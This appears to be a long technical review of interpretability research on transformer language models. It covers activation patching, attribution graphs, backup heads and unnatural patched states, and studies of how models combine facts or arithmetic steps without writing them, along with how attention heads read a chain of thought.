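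Hou and colleagues conclude that the model reasons by following the steps visible in its attention. Their ablation shows that the model needs the heads that select by rank, but it is weaker evidence about the order of the steps, because they removed heads by type and did not test the lower-layer and upper-layer stages separately.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run, so the researcher can change a specific piece of information while leaving the rest of the model intact. *Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The researcher records the model's states on a "clean" prompt, runs a "corrupted" prompt that has a different answer, and overwrites one state in the corrupted run with the corresponding clean one.

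The clean prompt might ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the corrupted prompt might ask about the animal that makes honey. The score for a run is the model's raw score for "eight" minus its raw score for "six". A recovery formula puts the effect of the patch on a common scale:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the clean run scores 4, the corrupted run −2 and the patched run 1, the recovery is

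$$\frac{1 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a recovery of 1 means it fully restored the clean score. A recovery of 0.5 means the patch moved the score halfway to its clean value, not that the state contains half of the information. The difference between two tokens' raw scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so "eight" is already 2.7 times as likely as "six" at a recovery of 0.5, compared with about 55 times as likely in the clean run. Recoveries for different states don't have to add up to 1, because the same information can pass through many states in turn, and patching any one of them may restore the answer.

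The test can detect only information that differs between the two prompts. Both prompts above ask about legs, so a state that encodes only "legs" is the same in both runs, and patching it has no effect even though it may be important. To study that state, the researcher would need another pair of prompts, perhaps one about legs and one about eyes.

Causal scrubbing, a variant of patching, tests a claim about what a component's output represents. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a six-layer model to find paths through tree diagrams. They suspected that the output of the attention head in layer $l$ represents the node $l-1$ steps above the goal. If so, swapping that output between two trees with the same node in that position should not affect the model's performance. They made such swaps and used the model's loss to measure how much of its advantage over random guessing remained. For paths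 of up to five steps, the figure was close to 100%. On longer paths, swaps in the last two layers made the model confidently choose wrong answers, so those heads must do more than the researchers had proposed. This test is stricter than ordinary patching, which can show that a component matters for the answer even when the researcher is wrong about what it represents.

Patching and probing can point to different layers in the same model. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers to compare or sort invented entities. In models that answered directly, without a chain of thought, probes decoded the answer best near the output, but patching had its strongest effects in layers 1 to 7. One likely explanation is that later layers complete a comparison using facts from the early states. Once the model has copied those facts to other positions,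 restoring them at their original position changes little. Researchers also patch states across a whole written chain to help show what different layers do while the model writes.

### Attribution graphs

A patching experiment tests one state, or one group of states, at a time. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, estimate many connections in a single prompt at once. The method first trains a substitute for the model's MLPs that builds each output from a small number of "features", most of which respond to something a person can recognise. It then runs the prompt and holds the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed at the values from that run. With those fixed, the direct contribution of one feature to another is a simple product of the first feature's activation and a connection weight:

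$$c_{s \to t} = x_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If a "spider" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to an "eight" feature has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to "eight". Suppose an "animal" feature contributes 0.5, and an error term, which covers whatever the substitute fails to reproduce, contributes another 0.5. The total is then 4, and "spider" accounts for three quarters of it. The researchers remove the weakest connections and draw the rest as a graph from the words of the prompt to the answer.

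An edge in the graph shows that one node contributes directly to another in the substitute model. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't show why a head attended to one position instead of another. The original model may also reach the same output by different steps, so the graph is a hypothesis about how that model works. Researchers test the important edges by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

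### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary if the answer fails without it, and sufficient if restoring it alone brings the answer back. Ablation and knockout test necessity. Patching a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient, and patching a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the clean state it replaces is necessary.

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose two heads, A and B, can both carry "spider" to the last position. One model can produce the answer with a signal from either head, while another needs signals from both.

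| | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| One signal is enough | answer survives | answer returns |
| Both signals are needed | answer fails | answer does not return |

A is sufficient but not necessary in the first model and necessary but not sufficient in the second, so a researcher who ran only one of the tests could wrongly conclude that A plays no part. Even a sufficient state depends on the rest of the run. In the example about legs, the corrupted prompt still supplies the question.

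### Backup routes

The first row of the table describes two heads that are active at the same time. Language models can also have backups that become active only when the main component fails. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) cites earlier work on "backup heads", which take over for other heads that have been ablated, and on a broader pattern of self-repair called the hydra effect.

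Suppose head A normally adds 3 to the score for "eight". When a researcher removes A, a later head adds 2.5 more than before. The total falls by only 0.5, so A looks almost irrelevant even though it supplied nearly all of the score in the normal run. Removing both heads together, or holding the later head at its original output while removing A, would reveal A's role. But the researcher must know which head compensates, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of components.

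A large effect from an ablation is better evidence than a small one, because a small effect could mean either that the model doesn't use the component or that another component can replace it.

### When a patch creates an unnatural state

Interventions can also produce positive results that are weak evidence of how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose each of the model's natural states is a pair of numbers within a distance of 1 from the origin, and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural states. If a researcher replaces the second number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1). This is about 1.41 from the origin, so the model never produces it on its own.

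Grant and colleagues tested three common types of intervention and found that all of them moved hidden states outside their natural distribution. Sometimes this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. In the cases they call pernicious, the unnatural state activates a pathway that ordinary text does not. The model may then give the expected answer by a route it doesn't normally use, or change its behaviour in a way the experiment doesn't measure. Copying an entire state from a real run avoids mixing numbers within that state, but still places it among states from a different text.

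In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four open models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to find out whether researchers could detect such cases. The pathways did nothing on any normal test prompt. After an intervention succeeded, they could switch the pathways off to check whether the success had depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

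Measuring how far the patched state lay from natural ones didn't help. On the pronoun task, wrong-route successes were farther from the nearest natural state than genuine ones only 21% to 46% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Liu and Chen had more success with a test that forces later neurons back into the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. This worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of neurons was unusual.

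The risk was greatest for distributed alignment search, a form of patching that uses training to find the direction whose replacement changes the answer most reliably. When the planted pathways were present and pushed individual neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on them. The training rewards only the right answer, so it does not favor directions that use the model's normal route.

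Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen deliberately excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. These figures could be too low, since the check misses unusual combinations of normal values. They still suggest that the problem is more serious for optimised searches than for simple patches.

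### Can a function sit in one layer?

Hochman and colleagues used patching to find out which layers a model needs to recall a fact. They gave 2,000 prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", to each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

They first looked for the layer at which the model could stop processing the name. They copied the state at the name from one layer into all the layers above it and found the lowest layer at which the model still answered "German". On average, this was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen. They then passed the name through only some of the layers below that point. The layers they skipped received states for another name, such as Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". In the Merkel example, skipping from the embedding to layer 5 made the model answer "English". Skipping from the embedding to layer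 4 preserved "German", and so did a further jump from layer 4 to layer 8.

Most facts needed several layers. The average path had about six stages in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding as one. In Qwen, 79% of paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33% in Llama, so the title's "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better. Most facts in Llama went through an unbroken series of early layers.

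The final state on the path was almost always necessary, since overwriting it and the states above it with those for the other name made the model fail more than 99% of the time. But when the team supplied only that final state to the later layers and used the other name everywhere below, Llama failed on 45% of the prompts and Qwen on 56%. In those cases, the model also needed the name's earlier states. Some of these earlier states matter because later positions read the name before the model has finished processing it. This early reading was necessary in about half of Llama's paths and 64% of Qwen's.

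When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into higher layers, they found a second working path for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, they could also join the beginning of one path to the end of the other. The search tries only a fraction of the possible combinations, so more working paths probably exist.

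The paper acknowledges that it is unclear whether the models use these alternative paths in an undisturbed run. The measured depth of a path also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of the correct name's most recent state instead of the other name's, Llama's alternative paths ended near layer 18 instead of layer 14, but the number of layers they used barely changed. The evidence that recall takes several layers is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly where an alternative path ends.

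These results may explain why, as earlier research found, the best layers for editing a fact are often not the ones where patching seems to locate it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by disrupting a step that recall depends on, even if the fact isn't stored there.

The same caution applies to a claim that a model "decides to refuse in layer 20". Suppose a researcher patches the hidden state at layer 20 and a refusal turns into compliance. That state also contains what the lower layers added, so the decision may have formed in a much earlier layer. Patching only what layer 20 adds would be a more specific test, but even if it changed the outcome, other layers might be equally necessary. If the outcome stayed the same, a backup mechanism could have compensated. Patching can more safely show by which layer the decision exists in a usable form, for the particular model and prompts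 tested.

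## How does a model combine several steps without writing them down?

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and his wife was Yoko Ono. If the next token has to begin the answer, the model must combine both facts in a single forward pass. Researchers call this latent multi-hop reasoning, or silent reasoning. Each fact is a hop, and Lennon, the unstated link between them, is the bridge entity.

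In the simplest account, the model takes the steps in the order a person would, with a separate band of layers for each hop. The early layers retrieve Lennon at the token "Imagine". Attention heads in the middle layers copy that information to the last token, "is", where the upper layers use it to retrieve Yoko Ono. This account fits many two-hop questions about facts, but it fits longer questions and arithmetic less well.

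### Early evidence for two hops

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested each reasoning step, or hop, separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate answer, or bridge, is Stevie Wonder.

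To test the first hop, the researchers applied the logit lens at the end of the song title and recorded the score for the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", so that the phrase no longer described him. If the model works out whom the phrase describes, his score should be higher with the original prompt. At the 7B model's best layer, his score was higher in 71% of the comparisons that changed the song and 63% of those that changed the relation, where chance is 50%. The 70B model reached 78% and 76%.

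For the second hop, they asked whether stronger recall of Wonder brings the model's answer closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They moved the hidden state $x$ slightly in the direction that raises the recall score $R$ fastest,

$$x(\alpha) = x + \alpha\,\nabla_x R(x)$$

and checked whether the output probabilities for the two prompts became more alike. They did in 64% of cases for the 7B model, 65% for the 13B and 61% for the 70B. Larger models were therefore better at finding the bridge but no better at using it.

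Both tests succeeded together on up to 46% of prompts in the 7B model, compared with 25% by chance. If success on one test were unrelated to success on the other, we would expect about 45% (0.71 × 0.64), so the joint figure adds little to the separate ones. Both tests also count only the direction of a change, so a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. They are evidence that the route exists, but not that it usually determines the answer.

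The results varied a lot by question type. For 12 of the 52 types, the 70B model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts, the rate expected if each hop succeeded 80% of the time.

### Hopping too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where each hop takes place. They built 82,020 two-hop questions and tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. A model might link "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono without first identifying Lennon, so they discarded any question the model could still answer after they removed a part needed for the first hop, such as the song or the word "performer". This excluded 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately.

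They applied Patchscopes to the hidden states at "Imagine" and at the last token. On correctly answered questions, the bridge was readable at "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. To detect information passing to the last token, they combined Patchscopes with the logit lens and with attention knockout over seven layers at a time. At least one of these methods detected it in 78% to 97% of correct cases. The averages for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, suggest what goes wrong in the failures:

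| Average layer of first detection | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information passes to the last token | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Correct final answer readable at the last token | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model failed, the bridge became readable at "Imagine" later, after information had already left that position. The evidence for this pattern is uneven, since the bridge came later in the failures of four models but slightly earlier in those of Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. The figures for information passing also aren't fully comparable, because a knockout had to make the answer wrong in the successes but only had to change the output in the failures.

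A delay of a few layers can keep a model from using a fact it stores. Suppose a model stores the fact about Lennon's wife in the MLPs of layers 4 to 10. When a question names Lennon, his name enters below layer 1 and passes through all of these layers. In the two-hop question, his identity first appears partway up the stack. If it appears in the output of layer 8, it can reach the last token at layer 9, and the MLPs of layers 9 and 10 can still supply the fact. If it first appears in the output of layer 12, it reaches the last token at layer 13 at the earliest, and by the routing rule it cannot go back down to the layers that store the fact.

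Biran and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call back-patching. They recorded a hidden state at a high layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same position in a lower layer. For 32% to 66% of the questions the model had failed, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such choices, so some of these successes may be luck, and no one would know in advance which choice to make. But at the last token in Llama 2 13B, most successes came from moving a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as we would expect if the idea is right.

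### Why knowing both facts is not enough

The improvement from back-patching could come from the model's access to its lower layers or from having more layers in which to finish. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer evidence that access to the right layers matters. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what was in its training data.

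The model learned every fact individually, but only some of them, the practised facts, also appeared in two-hop training questions. After long training, the model answered new combinations of practised facts perfectly. Later, it improved on questions that began with an unpractised fact and ended with a practised one. When the second fact was unpractised, accuracy stayed near chance however long the training lasted.

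The bridge entity was readable from the model's hidden states by layer 5. To test whether this representation was usable, the team replaced it with the hidden state for the same entity from an unrelated fact. Early in training the swap made the answer wrong, but later it usually didn't, and accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. By then, the model had learned to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it.

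The model's difficulty with two-hop questions came from its upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear transformation could reproduce nearly everything that happened after layer 5 on such questions. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up the second fact, starting from a hidden state, and they had learned to do this only for practised facts.

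As a test, Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on the unpractised facts, presented as pairs of hidden states for the entity and the relation. Accuracy on the questions the model had been failing rose substantially, even though this training included no two-hop questions. The number of layers hadn't changed, so before the extra training the upper layers must have lacked the facts in a form they could use.

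These results support the idea that each hop has its own band of layers, at least in a small model. They also show that the model has to learn a fact twice, because the fact must be available in the lower band when it comes first and in the upper band when it comes second. A model trained on ordinary text may learn common facts twice, since they appear in many settings. This seems less likely for rare facts.

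### When the answer appears before the bridge

Longer questions are harder to reconcile with the idea that each hop has its own band of layers. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with two, three and four hops. They used only questions where the model got both the full question and every separate fact right. The table gives their averages for Llama 3 8B, before they filtered out noisy readings. The subject is the entity the question starts from, like "Imagine" above.

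| Hops in the question | Layer where the first bridge is readable at the subject | Layer where the answer is readable at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge becomes readable before the answer, as expected, which may be why earlier studies found that order. On four-hop questions, the answer was readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge, even after filtering. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. At the last token of those questions, the order was completely reversed, with the answer becoming readable at layer 4.2 on average, the third bridge at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4.

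The result is weaker in GPT-J-6B, the other model they tested. The answer came later than the first bridge on average for questions of every length, though only 42 four-hop questions met the conditions. Biran and colleagues' data also show a milder version of the result. In three of their six models, the answer became readable at the last token earlier, on average, than the bridge did. That doesn't contradict their account, because the bridge had usually been readable much earlier at "Imagine".

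Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, at several positions, and that attention in the deeper layers selects the relevant ones. An answer recalled early then acts as something like an intuition. To test whether early recall affects the choice of answer, they added noise to the subject's name in one run and inserted the resulting hidden states into a normal run. They conclude that it does, especially in the weaker model and on questions with more hops.

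A model may reach an early answer by guessing from the question's wording rather than by reasoning through the chain. A question that asks for a continent, for example, leaves so few possibilities that a guess will often be right. The conditions for including a question did not rule out such guesses, whereas Biran and colleagues tried to filter them out. The inversion shows that the order in which entities become readable is a poor guide to the order in which a model computes them. It doesn't show that the model never uses the bridge. To test that, researchers have to change the bridge and see what happens to the answer.

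### Changing the intermediate step

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave several of Anthropic's Claude models the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and found "spider" in the J-lens at intermediate layers. When they swapped the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" at every position, the models' top answer changed from 8 to 6.

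They repeated the swap on 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the bridge with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that matched the new bridge became the model's top choice in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The model used the bridge before it had computed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tried swapping the bridges and swapping the answers at different depths, and found that the bridge swap took effect about 17% earlier. If the vector for "spider" had already contained some "eight", and the one for "ant" some "six", the bridge swap would have changed the answer directly, and both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

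The intermediate step can also be a plan or a strategy. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the J-lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme for the next line. When the team swapped it for "light", the model also changed the word before the rhyme, writing "morning light" instead of "coming fight". In another test, the model had to repeat or switch its previous choice between A and B, depending on whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The J-lens showed which strategy the model had settled on, and swapping the vectors for the two strategies reversed the choice.

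The team also built a vector for each bridge without the J-lens and split it into a J-space component and a remainder, as they did in their work on verbal reports. This time they built each vector by averaging the hidden states from several prompts that implied the same bridge in different ways, then subtracting the average for all bridges. The J-space component typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance. The table shows how often each swap produced the new answer across 90 questions.

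| What the team swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The remainder had much more effect here than on verbal reports. Most of that effect disappeared when the team held the J-space fixed, so later layers must have been reading the bridge from the remainder and writing it into the J-space. The remainder may therefore be part of how the model normally finds the bridge, even though later layers mostly read it from the J-space.

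Swaps are less reliable for some kinds of concept. In another experiment, the team swapped one item for another, such as France for China, on prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps of countries worked best, and swaps of number words worked poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in a way that doesn't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

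### Several steps in the same stretch of layers

The J-lens detected intermediate numbers in a longer calculation. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 to the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which involves the unwritten results 21 and 42. None of the three numbers was visible in roughly the first third of the layers. The number 21 reached the top of the J-lens list about 71% of the way through the model, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths at which each number affected the calculation.

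This is a clear example of silent reasoning in steps, but it doesn't fit very well with the idea that each step happens in a fixed band of layers. The first intermediate result appeared more than two thirds of the way up, while the bridge in Llama 3 8B was readable a little over a quarter of the way up. Different models and lenses may explain some of that gap. The task may also matter, since a model might delay a calculation until it reaches the last token.

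In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B can combine several steps without writing them down. They gave it sums of three numbers, such as 42 + 20 + 15, and tested how little communication between tokens it needed. In the first 15 of its 32 layers, they replaced the state at each token with its average over many sums in which that token stayed the same and the other numbers varied. The state at "20" could still represent 20 as part of a sum, but it contained no information about 42 or 15.

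They then let the last token attend to the numbers in only two layers, after which it had to complete the calculation without further access to them. Every token could also attend to the marker at the start of the text, because the model breaks down without it. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the intact model got right. Llama therefore doesn't need to work out 42 + 20 at an earlier token and pass on the result. The intact model also relies on this short transfer. When the team blocked the last token from attending to the others in just the first of those two layers, performance fell sharply on every arithmetic task.

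In the "Imagine" example, by contrast, the model finds the intermediate result at an earlier token. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that training pushes each position to predict its own next token and leaves little capacity for results that only a later token will need. If so, the difference may be that Lennon helps predict what comes right after "Imagine", since text about the song often mentions him, whereas 62 is of little use for predicting the plus sign after 42 + 20. No one has tested this explanation directly.

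The route also depends on the problem's phrasing. The restricted model did equally well when asked in words for "the sum of" two numbers. But of the problems that the intact model got right, it solved only 0.5% when the same addition came as a story about John's and Jane's cookies, and 0.1% when it came as a short Python program. Those versions must require communication between tokens that the restricted model lacks. If the route changes this much for simple addition, what we learn about the layers from one kind of prompt may not apply to another.

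### Shortcuts in place of steps

A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model went through the intermediate steps. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, studied this with chains of small equations, such as

$$a = 6 + 2, \qquad b = a - 3, \qquad c = 4 + b$$

Suppose a model is given $a = 6 + 2$, $b = a - 3$ and $c = b + 4$. It can find $c$ by working out $a$ and then $b$, or it can skip both and combine the numbers directly as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. The shortcut fails if the second equation is $b = 3 - a$, because subtracting $a$ reverses the sign of each number in it, so the correct result is 3 − 6 − 2 + 4 = −1. Researchers can therefore use equations that subtract a variable to test which method a model uses.

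The team trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of one to five equations, using arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the model learned to work in steps. It solved every new problem of the lengths it had trained on, as well as 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. Activation patching showed that each equation's result formed at the end of that equation, in higher layers than the previous result. When the team changed the early numbers but kept the second result the same, the effect on later steps largely vanished, as one would expect if the model passes on only the result.

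When the team shuffled the order of the equations during training, the model learned the shortcut instead. Its accuracy on five-step problems was 92% when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did, even with the equations in their natural order. The stepwise model's accuracy changed only slightly with the number of such equations, so these problems aren't much harder for a model that works in steps.

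Lin and colleagues then gave three-step problems to four large models from 2024 and told them to answer directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% when no equation subtracted a variable to about 30% when two did. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. This evidence is behavioural, since the team couldn't examine GPT-4o's internals, but the shortcut would produce this pattern of errors. The finding may not apply to newer models. The sequence of 21, 42 and 49 in Opus 4.5 shows a later model going through the steps, although only on one kind of problem.

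Models can take shortcuts on factual questions too. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed their knowledge of the first fact. A model may also combine methods, recalling a likely answer early and then confirming or replacing it once it has found the bridge.

### Reasoning with the J-space removed

Swaps test one concept at a time. Gurnee and colleagues tested how much reasoning depends on the J-space overall by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every position of a prompt, over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They kept the directions for any of the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning and not simply stop it from saying the answer.

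Sonnet 4.5 normally scored close to 100% on the two-hop questions, and the widest ablation reduced this to nearly zero. On ordinary text, the same ablation changed the model's predictions far less at most positions. The exceptions were often words that depended on something the text only implied, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those places, the model still wrote something plausible but more generic.

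| Little change, even with the widest ablation | Fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-hop questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions |
| Judging sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Translation, summaries and sonnets |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs its J-space for flexible reasoning but not for more automatic tasks. The table only partly supports this division. Many trivia questions need just one fact, yet performance on them collapsed, while multiple-choice questions that also test knowledge were unaffected. The difference may depend as much on whether the model has to produce an answer as on whether it has to reason towards one. Damage of any kind may also affect performance less when the model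 only has to choose between options.

The comparison on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, is more informative because both conditions use the same problems. The ablation did much more harm when Sonnet 4.5 had to answer directly than when it could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written steps replace intermediate results the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. This fits the routing rule, since every layer can use a written result.

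### Passing hidden states back down

A model can return a result to its lower layers without writing it down if it runs those layers twice. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of their small model in which the top four layers used the same weights as the bottom four. The output of the first pass became the input to the second, so the model could look up both facts with the same weights. This looped model succeeded on all four combinations of practised and unpractised facts, including those the ordinary model had failed on.

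Models trained to reason in continuous hidden tokens do something similar from one position to the next, by feeding their final hidden state back in as the next input. If such a model finds "Lennon" in an upper layer, it can pass that result to layer 1 at the next position and look up his wife from there, without writing his name.

An ordinary model can't work this way without further training. Its final hidden states mostly represent the next word, and its first layer is trained to take word embeddings as input, so the top layers have to be trained to produce states that the bottom layers can use. These states may also hold several possibilities at once, whereas writing a word would commit the model to one. A lens fitted to ordinary text may not decode these states correctly.

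## What do the different layers do while a chain of thought is written?

A language model runs all its layers again for every token of a chain of thought. In a common account of each pass, the early layers parse the text, the middle layers reason about it, and the late layers prepare the output. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an early search for such a division in a full-sized language model in *How to think step-by-step*, and concluded that Llama-2 7B changes what it does about halfway up its 32 layers.

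### A change halfway up Llama-2

Dutta and colleagues used puzzles about invented creatures so that the model couldn't answer from memory. This was also meant to reduce the role of the MLPs, where models are thought to store many facts. In one puzzle, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the question is whether Max is bright. After being shown six worked examples, the model writes that Max is a lempus, that lempuses are tumpuses, that Max is therefore a tumpus, and so on until it reaches the answer.

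The team divided this chain into ten predictions. Five decide what the next statement will be about, three copy a word from the question, and two infer something new, such as that Max is a tumpus. The team didn't find a separate set of heads for each kind of prediction. They scored all 1,024 heads by their importance for inference and replaced the outputs of the least important ones with averages from other puzzles. With 361 to 549 heads left intact, the model still made 88% to 100% of its earlier correct predictions, including those that only required deciding or copying.

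Three measurements provide evidence that layers at different depths do different work. First, the team trained a small neural network to classify pairs of words, using their hidden states at the same layer, as linked by the puzzle, explicitly not linked, or unrelated. Accuracy rose from the first layer, peaked between layers 10 and 15, and then fell. Since the words are invented, attention must have moved information between them. Second, the team applied the unembedding to each head's output and checked whether the top word followed the current word anywhere in the text. Such matches became more common after layer 16, which suggests that the heads there rely more on the puzzle and less on patterns learned in training. Third, the team looked for heads whose output at the last position decoded to the correct next word. They found several for each prediction, all from about layer 16 upwards.

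To find out where these heads got the answer, Dutta and colleagues recorded three things for each head: the position it writes to (the target), the position it attends to most (the source), and the top word when they apply the unembedding to its output (the content). They started from a head that writes the answer and decoded the hidden state at its source, just below that head's layer. Then they looked for lower heads that had written the decoded word into that position, and repeated the search from each one. The search stopped at the first layer or the first token, producing a tree of heads.

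In one puzzle, the chain already included the statements that Stella is an impus and that an impus is a jompus. Three heads wrote the first token of "jompus" as the next word. Within their tree, four heads attended to "jompus" in the question and four to "jompus" in the chain the model had just written, so the model was drawing on both at once. Across the ten predictions, heads that took the answer from the chain appeared at the two inferences and at the decisions just before them, while the copying steps relied on the question. A few heads, mostly below layer 16, took the right word from the worked examples, where it had a different role.

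This tracing, like the second and third measurements, decodes lower layers with the logit lens, which is often unreliable there. The sharp change at layer 16 may therefore partly reflect where the lens starts to work. The first measurement avoids this problem but, like any probe, doesn't show that the model uses the relation. The tracing also follows only the largest attention weight and leaves out the MLPs. Finally, Llama-2 got every step right in only 36% of the puzzles.

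### Which heads read the chain when the model answers?

Reasoning models are a natural choice for studying what layers do during a chain of thought, because they write a long chain before the final response, which may or may not use it. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three models that DeepSeek made by training smaller Llama and Qwen models on the output of its large reasoning model R1. On 500 mathematics problems, the models' accuracy was roughly 10% higher when they wrote a chain than when the researchers made them skip it.

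Zhang and colleagues used 100 of the problems to measure how much total attention each head gave to the chain while the model wrote its response. They call the ten heads with the highest totals in each model "reasoning-focus heads". These were mostly in layers 8–16 of the Llama model, layers 14–22 of the larger Qwen model and layers 12–20 of the smaller one. Some heads in the lowest layers also had high totals, but they spread their attention almost evenly over tokens such as punctuation and prepositions, so their totals were high simply because the chain was long.

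In each model, one middle-layer head attended to the start of the chain of thought when the model began its response, and its attention moved forward through the chain as the response continued. It often stopped near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the chain finishes a solution and starts checking it. Sometimes the head attended to two or more passages at once, apparently because the chain contained a second solution or a check of the first.

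We should be careful not to read too much into this, because the team shows only one selected head per model, on three problems each. A response also usually presents the solution in the same order as the chain, so a head that just finds the matching passage and copies from it would produce the same pattern. In the simplest version of this explanation, these are induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. But the ten reasoning-focus heads in each model overlapped little with its ten strongest induction heads, which is some evidence against this version.

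Zhang and colleagues also suggest using these heads to find the source of an error. In their example, the smallest model should have simplified an expression to $6r^2 - 4r - 24$, but it left out the −24 and wrote $6r^2 - 4r$. It later stated that the constant term $C$ was 0. From this point, one reasoning-focus head in layer 16 attended strongly to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is just 0, so they infer that the model confused the two terms. But the model had already dropped the −24 before that remark, and it was correct that $6r^2 - 4r$ has no constant term. The head may have attended to a relevant passage, but the original mistake came earlier.

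To test whether the response depends on the chain, the team used activation patching on pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does. They padded the two texts to equal length, gave both chains a concluding phrase with the same wording, and swapped the hidden state at the phrase's answer token. In the example they present, the swap moved the model's preference up to about halfway from one answer to the other. If the preference was equally strong in both original runs, halfway would leave 5 and 6 equally likely. The effect was larger when the concluding phrase put the answer in the same "boxed" notation as the response.

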